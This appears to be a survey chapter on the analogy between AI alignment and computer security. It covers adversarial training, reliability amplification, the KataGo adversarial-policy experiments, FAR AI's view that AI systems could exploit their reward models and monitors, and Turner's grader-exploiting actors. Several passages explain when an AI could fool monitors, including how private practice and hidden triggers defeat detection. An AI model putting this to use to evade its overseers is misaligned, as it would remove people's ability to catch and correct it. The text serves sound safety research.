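Paul Christiano also thinks AI developers should learn from security, but he would accept a weaker standard. In a 2016 essay, he argued that security problems and AI control problems are basically the same. He expected the technical difficulties to appear first as security problems, because attackers would deliberately create situations in which AI systems fail.

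One commenter doubted that outsiders would find the most dangerous flaws first. For example, an AI might misbehave only when its input contains a secret password, which attackers would have trouble guessing but the AI may know. Another worried that the comparison would distract people from problems with no good counterpart in security, such as learning human values in detail. Christiano doubted that so much detail was critical, as long as people kept effective control of their AI systems. He also thought that any trouble caused by a gap between an AI's values and human values would most likely arise in a situation that an adversary had designed.

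Wei Dai hoped the analogy was loose enough that an AI wouldn't have to behave well on every input an attacker might choose. Christiano replied that it depends on the attacker. He would be happy with a system that could resist adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing resources, since a much stronger adversary could break into the building anyway. Ordinary security flaws troubled him because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

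Dai couldn't see how this more realistic adversary made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but a proof that relies on the adversary's limits needs a mathematical definition of "no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build", which seems very hard to write. The other is to find and fix the flaws before the adversary finds them. This fails if the adversary is even slightly smarter than the defenders, because it can find flaws they missed.

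Christiano thought the only viable candidate was adversarial training, in which a "red team" looks for inputs that cause disastrous behaviour and the developers train the AI to handle them. Dai objected that a red team finds only the kinds of flaw its abilities allow. Another AI built with the same resources might have different abilities and find different flaws. The red team also needs a human to judge what counts as a disaster, and there are bound to be some disasters that humans can't recognise.

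A rough calculation shows why Dai's point about different abilities is so important. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws. The red team finds and fixes each one with probability 0.95, and an attacker would find each one with probability 0.5. If their chances of finding a flaw are independent, the attacker finds at least one that the red team missed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

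To bring the attacker's chance of success down to 5%, the red team would have to find about 99.9% of the flaws. But if the attacker can find only flaws that the red team also finds, the attacker always fails, even if the red team misses half of all the flaws. The overlap between their abilities matters more than the percentage the red team finds, and is much harder to measure.

Christiano said he had nothing close to a solution, but he thought a plausible approach was to make bad inputs harder and harder to find. The goal was a system that would very probably behave well on any range of inputs that was easy enough to generate.

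### Amplifying reliability

This approach was part of a plan to build a powerful AI by combining many weaker agents that people could already trust. The combined system is more capable than any one agent but less reliable. If a job needs ten agents and each has an independent 1% chance of doing something terrible, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%. Christiano therefore needed a second step, reliability amplification, to make random failures rarer.

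The simplest way to do this is by majority vote. Suppose each of three judgements is right with probability R, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability R³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The total, which Lyons derived for computers with triplicated parts, is

3R² − 2R³.

If each judgement is right 90% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 97.2% of the time. A second round, which takes the majority of three such panels, raises this to 99.8%, and a third raises it to about 99.998%. Three rounds need only 27 judgements.

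Christiano gives a more dramatic example in *universality and security amplification*. He imagines many copies of himself working together, each with an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. Reliability amplification might turn them into a group that has the urge on one day in a billion. If the copies were fully independent and the voting perfect, a majority vote of three would reduce the rate to about three days in a trillion, so his target leaves room for imperfections.

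An unreliable vote limits the benefit. Schulman (2003) describes a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied computers built from faulty parts. If each judgement is wrong with probability a, and the voting step itself reverses the right result with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

When judgements are wrong 10% of the time and the voting step fails 1% of the time, the first round of voting reduces the error rate to 3.7%, but further rounds never get it below 1%. If the voting step fails at least one time in six, voting on judgements that are each right more often than not gives a worse result than relying on a single one.

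Voting is also harder for agents with open-ended tasks than for computer parts. There may be 99 good answers and one bad one. If each agent picks one at random and can't recognise the others' answers as good, no answer gets a majority and the agents can't exclude the bad one. Christiano suggests that three agents discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote for all the proposals they approve of. This requires agents of roughly equal ability. If one is a malicious superintelligence and the other two are well-meaning humans, voting will probably not help, because the superintelligence can influence how the humans vote.

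### Inputs that fool every copy

Voting among copies of an AI relies on their errors being independent, and an attacker can choose inputs that make the errors coincide. Suppose 1% of inputs fool every copy. On the rest, the copies err independently, and each copy is right 90% of the time overall. With random inputs, a majority of three is wrong about 3.3% of the time, and a second round, which takes the majority of three such majorities, reduces the error to 1.2%. More rounds bring it closer to 1%, so tests with random inputs would suggest that the method is working well. But an attacker who can find inputs in the bad 1% can make every copy fail every time, however many copies there are.

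Voting among copies of a system can make it easier to fool. If an input fools each copy independently with probability 0.6, it fools a majority of three copies with probability 0.65. If three such groups then vote, it fools a majority of the groups with probability 0.72.

Machine learning in general has a similar weakness. It works very well when each example is an independent draw from the same distribution, but Goodfellow, in *A Research Agenda* (2019), warns that it can perform very poorly when these assumptions don't hold. An attacker can violate both by choosing unusual inputs and repeating any that work.

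For this reason, Christiano treats security amplification as a separate problem. It aims to make bad inputs harder to find, even if some always exist. Suppose that finding one initially takes a thousand steps of search, and that each round of amplification makes the search ten times longer. After ten rounds, it takes ten trillion steps, so attackers with limited resources will fail even though the system is still imperfect.

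He proposed dividing an input among many copies of an agent so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A separate copy could look at each word while others reason about the sentence more abstractly, and perhaps no copy would read the dangerous phrase. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which a copy was likely to produce the phrase itself, which is probably much harder.

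A persuasive but wrong argument is harder to guard against, because splitting up the words doesn't help if some copy eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano hoped that copies could check its steps without any of them seeing the whole. He expected it to be hard to tell whether a round had improved security at all, so the tenfold gain above is only an illustration. The method also wouldn't fix weaknesses that training introduces. He later added that dividing up the work this way can't succeed on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Dai's question about how to secure a system against unfamiliar attacks therefore remained open.

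### Avoiding an adversary altogether

Developers might not need an answer if they can avoid creating a powerful adversary. Rohin Shah, the commenter who thought that people need very low failure rates before an adversary exists, made this case in the 2019 discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. His first choice is to build AI systems that try to do what people want. If that isn't possible, he would keep AI systems from becoming too powerful, or not build them. He would try to secure a hostile system far more powerful than its makers only as a last resort.

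For example, developers might rely on a detector that warns them if a model starts to work against them. The detector has to be extremely reliable, but as long as it works, no strong opponent is trying to fool it. Its failures would be more like accidents, and redundancy helps much more against accidents than against inputs an attacker has chosen.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky and his colleagues also wanted to avoid adversaries but didn't think it was easy. In Bensinger's account, Yudkowsky believes that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in keeping AI systems from becoming powerful adversarial optimisers, and that designers need the security mindset mainly for this, rather than as a precaution for use after something has gone wrong. Bensinger described the task as balancing on a knife's edge, because a system has to be capable enough to matter without searching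 in ways that become dangerous.

He supported this with Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies*, which uses models to show that a strong search magnifies small errors whether or not it is hostile. Garrabrant had told him that this might be the core idea behind the security mindset. On this account, the original problem is a search that reaches extreme situations and finds loopholes, while an adversary is a likely result of getting the design badly wrong.

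Shah said this helped him understand MIRI's position, but he had a different picture of powerful AI. He thought a system pursuing one simple, explicit goal would break common-sense rules so often that it would be useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. He thought more useful systems would probably be uncertain about what people want. Since extreme situations are good for only a few possible goals, an uncertain system would have reason to avoid them. He also hoped AI systems would cause smaller disasters first, which would show developers possibilities they had failed to imagine.

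The two also disagreed about how much to rely on gradual progress. Yudkowsky wants methods that still work if an AI turns out to be much more capable than its designers intended. Shah agreed that such methods would be better if they had no drawbacks, but they might take a lot of extra time, and he didn't know whether people had it. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* had treated Yudkowsky's argument as resting on a prediction of sudden jumps in capability. After the discussion, its author saw another reason for Yudkowsky's caution. Yudkowsky does expect very fast progress, but he also thinks designers shouldn't assume that jumps won't happen, just as a security expert wouldn't assume that nobody will try a certain attack.

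This kind of caution is easiest to justify when mistakes are irreversible, as Yudkowsky expects them to be on the first critical try.

### Training that doesn't think back

Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the security analogy misdescribes alignment work. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none. But if a method gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, won't learn to defeat the method. Pope therefore considers a method with this success rate very close to a full solution.

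He is right that a fixed failure rate is much better than one that rises as an opponent learns. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many developers use the method and whether anyone can contain the system when it fails.

Pope accepts that adversaries exist, such as users who deliberately look for prompts that make ChatGPT and other chatbots break their rules. But he points out that ChatGPT itself doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. He also argues that good values can't require perfect resistance to every input, because humans don't have it. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any decent person behave badly. We still trust decent people, partly because they try to stay out of such situations, and an AI could do the same.

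This would make the standard considerably easier to meet, since an AI that avoids corrupting inputs needn't behave well on every input. Avoidance helps less if someone else chooses the inputs, or if the AI can't recognise the dangerous ones. Pope thinks it is far easier to create an AI that wants to avoid successful attacks than one that is immune to them, and he saw weak signs of this preference in 2023 chatbots.

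Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary, but argues that it can't interfere with developers' choices about how to train it because it doesn't exist yet. A commenter replied that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may be hostile even though the search isn't. The commenter thought that most choices of training data and scoring rule would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, and that designers need the security mindset to choose well. Pope thought developers had already made enormous progress. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text before anyone trains them for a particular task, and he cited evidence that this helps them generalise sensibly from limited instructions instead of exploiting shortcuts.

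Both agreed that training itself has no intentions, but they disagreed about how often it produces a system with intentions. The analogy with computer security can't show who is right.

However, training can lead a system to exploit a flaw without intending to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers methods in which developers use helper systems to train or check a main system. If the main system gets a higher score whenever a helper makes a mistake in its favour, training encourages it to cause such mistakes. The article rates this incentive as high when the helper is a reward model and when AI systems debate each other to help a human judge them, but low when the main system learns to imitate examples. These ratings are subjective, but the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured is a clear case of a system exploiting a reward model.

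The same can happen with tools that let developers inspect a model's reasoning. As Shah noted, if developers use these tools to penalise bad reasoning during training, they may select models whose bad reasoning the tools can't detect.

Pope's contrast between training and attackers therefore holds best for methods that don't optimise a system against an imperfect checker. When a method does optimise against one, training adapts to the checker's flaws much as an attacker would, though without planning ahead. How serious this is depends partly on whether checkers lose their exploitable flaws as they improve, which experiments with Go programs have tested directly.

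### Delegating to a possible adversary

People may also want to use an AI without knowing whether it is an adversary. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) offer an economic model of this choice in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, an AI decides which patients to treat, and is either fully aligned with the designer or trying to do as much damage as possible. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

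In the main example, treatment would help 400 of 900 patients. Treating everyone would be worth −100, so without an AI the designer does best to treat nobody.

An AI with detailed medical information could do much better or much worse. The designer can't check its reasoning but can fix the number of patients it treats. If this number is 400, an aligned AI may choose 400 patients whom treatment helps, for a total of 400, while a hostile one may choose 400 whom it doesn't help, for a total of −400. Fudenberg and Liang prove that as long as the information is unrestricted, the designer must risk at least one unit of loss for each unit of possible gain, however many patients are treated.

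Restricting the information does improve it. Suppose the designer makes the data less detailed, so that the AI can't pick out any group of patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting but can still identify patients who are certain to benefit. The best number to treat is then 150, and an aligned AI gains 150. A hostile AI still has to help 50 of the patients it treats while failing the other 100, so it loses only 50. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to a slightly tighter limit.

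| Lowest chance of benefit the AI can single out | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Possible gain per unit of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | −400 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 150 | 150 | −50 | 3 |
| 3/8 | 100 | 100 | −25 | 4 |

A tighter limit makes delegation safer per unit of gain but reduces the gain. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 should reject the unrestricted AI, which has a weighted value of −100. This designer's best choice is the AI in the second row, which has a weighted value of 25.

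The ideal restriction on the AI depends on how likely treatment is to help. When treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should let the AI identify patients who will clearly benefit but limit its ability to identify those whom treatment would harm. When treatment is likely to help, the reverse is true. Delegating to the AI is most attractive for groups whose chance of benefit is close to one half. If three age groups have chances of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, an increasingly cautious designer stops using the AI for the 1/10 group first and for the 4/9 group last.

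This supports the contest view in one respect, because the designer limits the damage without improving the AI's motives. But the limits have to hold. They do in the model, where the AI can't treat more patients than the designer allows or work out the withheld information from what it has. A capable adversary would try to do both, so designers who relied on these limits would have an ordinary security problem, including the risk of leaks like the one in the password program.

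Fudenberg and Liang consider a single round of decisions, so the designer never learns from results. In a repeated version, designers could test the AI on small stakes first, though a patient adversary might behave well until the stakes rose. The AI in their model either shares the designer's objective completely or opposes it completely, so the model can't be used to estimate how much harm a slight difference in objectives would do. They leave the partly aligned AI for future work.

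## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

On the contest view, a system doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough to beat its opponents. This seems to imply that we could compare two numbers, the system's strength and its opponent's. The board game Go is a good test of this, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and every game has a clear winner.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when the experiments below began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions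 the program examines before each move. They estimated that the 2022 version was stronger than any human when it used more than 128 visits.

### An opponent that specialises in one program's mistakes

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They started from random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones. KataGo stayed frozen during these games, so only the adversaries learned from them.

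One adversary was trained with just 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing when ending the game meant losing. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the modified KataGo, the new adversary used a completely different trick.

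The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could save itself by capturing the small group first, which even amateurs can see. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
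|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. More search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

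Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo by the original estimate, and 10% by a later one. With 100%, one could train a second KataGo, which would win half its games against the first. Christiano hoped for systems that could resist any adversary built with comparable resources, and KataGo falls well short of that.

Yet the adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and it ranked at about beginner level.

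People can also use the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several programs.

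### Strength is not a single scale

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call such results non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. Giving each player a single strength rating cannot explain all three results.

The Elo system, a common way of rating players, shows how badly a single number can fail. A player rated d points above another should win this share of their games:

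1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a gap of about 604 Elo points. If KataGo beats a casual player 99% of the time, the gap between those two is about 798 points. The adversary should then be about 1,402 points better than the casual player and lose to them about once in 3,200 games, but it usually loses.

Ratings work well enough among ordinary players because few of them specialise in one opponent's blind spot. For the same reason, a good record against ordinary players is weak evidence of how a program will do against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. If one opponent in 10,000 knew the ring attack and won 97% of the time with it, and KataGo beat everyone else, KataGo would win 99.99% of its games. Its next opponent could still be one who knows the attack and is nearly certain to win.

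KataGo trained by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot has little chance of discovering it. Before these experiments, there were still decent reasons to expect KataGo to be harder to exploit. Because Go is a contest, it had trained against an opponent all along, and in theory an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit.

### Attempts at repair

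In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a partly built ring of stones. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary while using only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

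Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, because KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* was more than 70% confident that most of the problem came from this reliance on small neighbourhoods and a shortage of examples. On the commenter's account, the network could classify a group as safe or unsafe by passing information between neighbouring stones, a shortcut that would work more than 99.9% of the time.

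In the table, "cost" is the computation used to train the new adversary, including any earlier adversaries it was developed from, as a share of the computation used to train its target.

| Defended program | Win rate of an earlier attack | Win rate of a new attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | a few per cent | 59% | 26% |
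| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The new attacks in the first three rows faced opponents using 4,096 visits. The transformer used 65,536 because it was weaker and needed a lot of search to reach the level of top humans. Its compute figure is high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only briefly. All four new attacks use a ring, and to a human they are minor variations. Someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's defence against one didn't carry over to the next.

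The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating positions blocked the recapture. The "gift attack", which exploited this mistake, won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits of search, but did worse when KataGo searched more. The developers added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, and it won no games against the May 2024 network.

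Training against attacks also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The version that had gone through nine rounds of this training was better against known attacks, but the original won 66% of games against it.

This doesn't mean that Go programs would need to play perfectly. Tseng and colleagues propose a much lower standard called human robustness. A program meets it if there is no point in a game where an ordinary skilled player could take over and reliably do much better. Every program they tested failed to meet this standard.

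The results are less bleak for defenders who can keep responding. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them. The last adversary did well partly because nobody trained KataGo against it. A developer who can tolerate losing some games might do quite well by patching quickly, but a patch comes too late if even one loss is unacceptable.

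*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a later network that combines both designs and judges rings more accurately, though Tseng and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable to some of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a way to find weaknesses in game-playing systems without training an adversary. If it worked for Go, it could make the most demanding part of the nine-round defence easier, but attackers could use it too.

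### When the weak program is a safety tool

Several of the Go researchers worked at FAR AI, a research nonprofit. In March 2023, FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the same weakness threatens most plans for aligning AI, because the main system could exploit its helper models the way the adversary exploits KataGo.

The risk is high for helpers that supply the training signal, such as the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. It is lower when the main system only imitates human examples, but imitation limits it to roughly human performance. Christiano's plan of combining many copies of a trusted agent falls in between. The copies have no incentive to fool one another, but each has a lot of information about the others' weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to the rest. Tools that only inspect a finished model are safer, but developers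 who adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails may select models that fool the tools, much as Shah warned.

FAR AI gave a 20% chance that people would solve this problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could always trick an AI into giving up an extra 10% in a trade.

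FAR AI doubted that robust helpers would arrive in time, so it wanted fault-tolerant alignment methods, which still work when some helpers fail. Computer security engineers similarly limit what each program may do so that a break-in does less damage. For alignment, developers could keep the main system from querying the tools that will later inspect it. They could also use several very different checks, so that if one is fooled, another can still detect the problem.

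Go gives some idea of how different those checks would have to be. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. If its chances against the two were independent, it would beat both in only about two of every thousand pairs of games. But the programs share the weakness, and Pelrine, who understood it, was often beating Leela Zero after only a few games of trial and error. A human amateur, though a far weaker player, would be a better second check than another Go program.

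FAR AI also suggested periodically returning the main system to an earlier state and training it again with the latest overseer. The overseer then only has to resist tricks it has already seen, which is easier than resisting every new one. In a similar experiment, Tseng and colleagues later took an adversary from before it had discovered the ring attack and trained it against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds. The adversary found another version of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So restarting doesn't stop a system from finding the same type of flaw, though here more search made the flaw much harder to exploit.

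### How far the result carries over

The adversary in these experiments had advantages that many real opponents lack. It played about a million games against a target that never changed, and losing carried no penalty. Someone trying to defraud a bank, or an AI trying to get past its monitors, may not get a second attempt after failing.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s and exposes the attacker with probability c, and that otherwise nothing happens and the attacker can try again. The chance of succeeding before being exposed is

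s / (s + c).

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attacker runs no risk of exposure, a patient attacker eventually wins. If each attempt also carries a 5% risk of exposure, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of winning before being exposed. Detection can therefore protect a system with many flaws, as long as the attacker has to look for them on the real system.

Training is the situation most like the Go experiments. A model in training may produce millions of answers for a reward model to score, and a failed attempt to fool the reward model only results in a low score. FAR AI's argument is therefore strongest for helpers that supply a training signal. It is weaker for a monitor that the main system has never encountered and that can have the system shut down.

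Go also differs from other tasks in ways that help the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well already means resisting an opponent, so Tseng and colleagues expect more open-ended tasks to be harder to secure. Work outside Go supports this expectation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of mathematically certified defences, describes a long cycle in which researchers design defences against specific attacks and others then find ways around them.

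But one blunder can decide a game of Go, and many other tasks are less sensitive to a single mistake. FAR AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs, and −10 for crashing. Anyone with the stickers could keep the car from arriving, but the flaw gives it no reason to crash. The reward model has to be right about crashes for the car to be safe, but it can be quite wrong about many other things.

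An attacker who can practise in private also avoids the risk of exposure. Pelrine learned the ring attack from records of games against one program and used it on others. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and use it on a secret one. If the attack works 97% of the time when the attacker first tries it on the real target, detecting failures offers little protection. Developers who rely on detection therefore have to keep their monitors, and anything that closely resembles them, away from the systems they monitor.

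## Systems that are not built to maximise a score

Developers only need to hide a monitor from the system it watches if that system would gain by fooling it. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers often create this incentive themselves and could avoid it by building a different kind of agent.

His example is an AI whose job is to make diamonds. In a common design, one part, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, scores each plan by how many diamonds it should produce. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the actor's only goal is a high score from the grader. The actor would then seek out a plan that causes the grader to give an enormous score by mistake, even if the plan would make no diamonds.

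The actor can do this without tampering with any equipment. The grader could be a formula inside the AI, or even a hypothetical question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan if he thought about it for a while. Turner objects to systems that pursue scores, not to the use of scores in training. Training scores shape a system, but the finished system may or may not pursue them.

The more plans an actor considers, the more accurate its grader must be. Suppose the actor can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, which gives 10²⁰ possible plans. If the grader wildly overrates one plan in a trillion, there are 100 million overrated plans, and an actor that compares every plan will pick one of them. An agent that thinks of three plans at random and takes the best has about a three in a trillion chance of considering an overrated one. Turner notes that people choose in roughly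 this way. If he picks one of three research projects while in a bad mood, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

Turner thinks a superintelligent actor would exploit the grader just as badly if the goal were as simple as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. He concludes that the difficulty comes from the design and has little to do with the complexity of human values.

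One repair is to make the grader more intelligent as the actor improves, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and writes plans to exploit it. Another repair is to accept any plan that scores above a high threshold, but he expects many terrible plans to pass. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. The Go experiments give his view some support, since KataGo was a far stronger player than the program that learned to beat it.

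### An agent that wants the thing itself

Turner compares two ways for a mother to deal with a son who misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first the results look the same. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives better ratings to plans that keep her son near the teacher. The boy who cares about ratings notices, and spends less effort on his work. Much later he discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use this trick, because it involves no work.

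Turner describes a value as a large collection of influences on an agent's decisions, which the agent doesn't try to maximise. A person who likes candy may grab it when they see it, plan a trip to get some when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy. Similarly, Turner expects that a superintelligence that loved pink diamonds and one that loved white diamonds would both make diamonds, but one that loved high ratings for diamond-making would not. This is why he thinks imperfect values can be good enough even though an imperfect grader isn't.

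He also sketches a program for such an agent. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. The agent can also make predictions about its own thinking. If it considers imagining in detail a superintelligence that is trying to trick it, it can foresee that it might come to believe in a bad plan and so make fewer diamonds, which gives it a reason not to start.

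This protection works only if the agent recognises a dangerous line of thought before following it. Turner grants that such an agent can still be wrong. Other people can mislead it, and one of its values can mislead another, as when someone who wants an expensive laptop tells themselves that buying it helps the economy. But the agent has no motive to seek out its own mistakes.

### Almost the right value

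Rohin Shah agreed that an AI with good values would avoid the problem, but asked how anyone would give it those values. The mother might instead produce a son who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

The same could happen with diamonds. If the AI sometimes holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera during training, and people reward it because they think the diamonds are real, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. Or people may reward it for making real diamonds when it was reasoning about how to make pretty, transparent rocks. It may then learn to value any such rock, and years later fill the universe with clear quartz.

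Turner answered that Shah's argument treated an agent's values as if they were under optimisation pressure, as a grader is, when they actually direct the optimisation. He argued that many influences make up a value, so removing one needn't ruin the result, and that people don't need perfect values to keep loving their mothers. Shah replied that he had never claimed values must be perfect. He would be fairly happy with an AI that had his own present values, even though he might revise them on reflection. He was worried about extra influences that point towards the wrong thing, rather than missing ones, because wrong values would direct the optimisation towards a bad outcome.

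Shah seems right about this. Turner shows that an agent has no reason to widen the gap between its own idea of a diamond and its choices, but the agent also has no reason to bring that idea closer to its designers' idea.

Another commenter defended Turner by arguing that fewer things have to go right for a system that pursues diamonds. It only needs to have the intended goal, while a system that pursues a grader's scores also needs a grader it can't exploit. If designers have an 80% chance of instilling the intended goal and an independent 10% chance of building such a grader, the first design has an 80% chance of working and the second has an 8% chance.

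Shah doubted that the two were independent. To instill the right value, designers have to detect when the AI does something for the wrong reason, and so does a good grader. Designers who can instill the right value may therefore already have most of what they need to build a good grader. If they always did, both designs would work 80% of the time. Shah also thought that a good grader would have access to the reasoning behind a plan and the history of the AI's training, and would reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match.

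He admitted that his argument was loose. Perhaps designers who can detect 80% of bad reasoning can instill a good enough value, while a safe grader would have to detect more than 99%. In that case, Turner's design would tolerate much more error. The dispute depends on these percentages, and neither of them had evidence about them. Shah and the commenter eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is more promising, though the commenter still favoured Turner's. Shah leaned towards graders for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can change its evaluations as they work it out.

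### Whose idea of a diamond?

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner was really objecting to simple, fixed graders that judge only outcomes and face an enormous range of plans, including very unusual ones. A grader that compared each plan with a billion examples and averaged their grades would be less brittle, because people could delete a few of the examples without much effect, just as a person can lose one habit and still like candy.

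He also thought that Turner's design hid the conflict without removing it. An AI that values diamonds directly wants diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from the programmer's in some odd case. The AI may then think it has found a brilliant new way to make diamonds, while the programmer thinks it has exploited a loophole. The AI won't avoid the plan, because nothing is wrong with it by the AI's own standards. The conflict is easy to overlook only because the programmer isn't part of the agent.

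This matters most for an agent that considers far-reaching plans. An agent that only makes small improvements to a diamond factory will rarely have to decide whether something strange counts as a diamond, but one that plans to rebuild a solar system may have to do so constantly. As another commenter told Turner, people who consider more plans are more likely to find an unusually good one, and also one that fools them.

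Turner answered that even a wide search isn't a search for the highest rating. The commenter wouldn't be eager to receive the plan they would rate highest, and would be wise to distrust it. Turner and Byrnes later talked, and Turner concluded that unclear writing had caused much of their disagreement. He revised his essay to say that he objects to agents whose main or only aim is the grader's output, and not to every agent that uses a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grader harmlessly.

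Byrnes later made a similar distinction. He said it is almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a hedonist plans their life around producing that feeling. Turner found nothing to disagree with. Turner's argument therefore succeeds against designs that make the AI plan around producing high scores. Byrnes's objection about whose idea of a diamond the AI has learned still applies to the revised argument.

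### Strange drives

Turner hoped for an AI whose idea of a diamond is close to ours. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect to get that close. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument of their 2025 book, current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training. The argument then proceeds like the exactness argument, from takeover to a nearly worthless future, but it assumes a larger error in the AI's values.

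In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the book doesn't rely heavily on fragility because he thinks current technology is too poor to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music. He expects goals that look roughly right in training but lead to completely different outcomes outside it. If he is right, showing that small errors are harmless would do little to answer his concern.

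Carlsmith isn't sure that AI drives will be so strange. Natural selection couldn't make people care about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes until recently. But language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from an enormous amount of human writing before developers start to shape their behaviour. He also complains that pessimists count bad behaviour, such as that of Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. A commenter on his essay replied that the good behaviour is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected it from today's systems.

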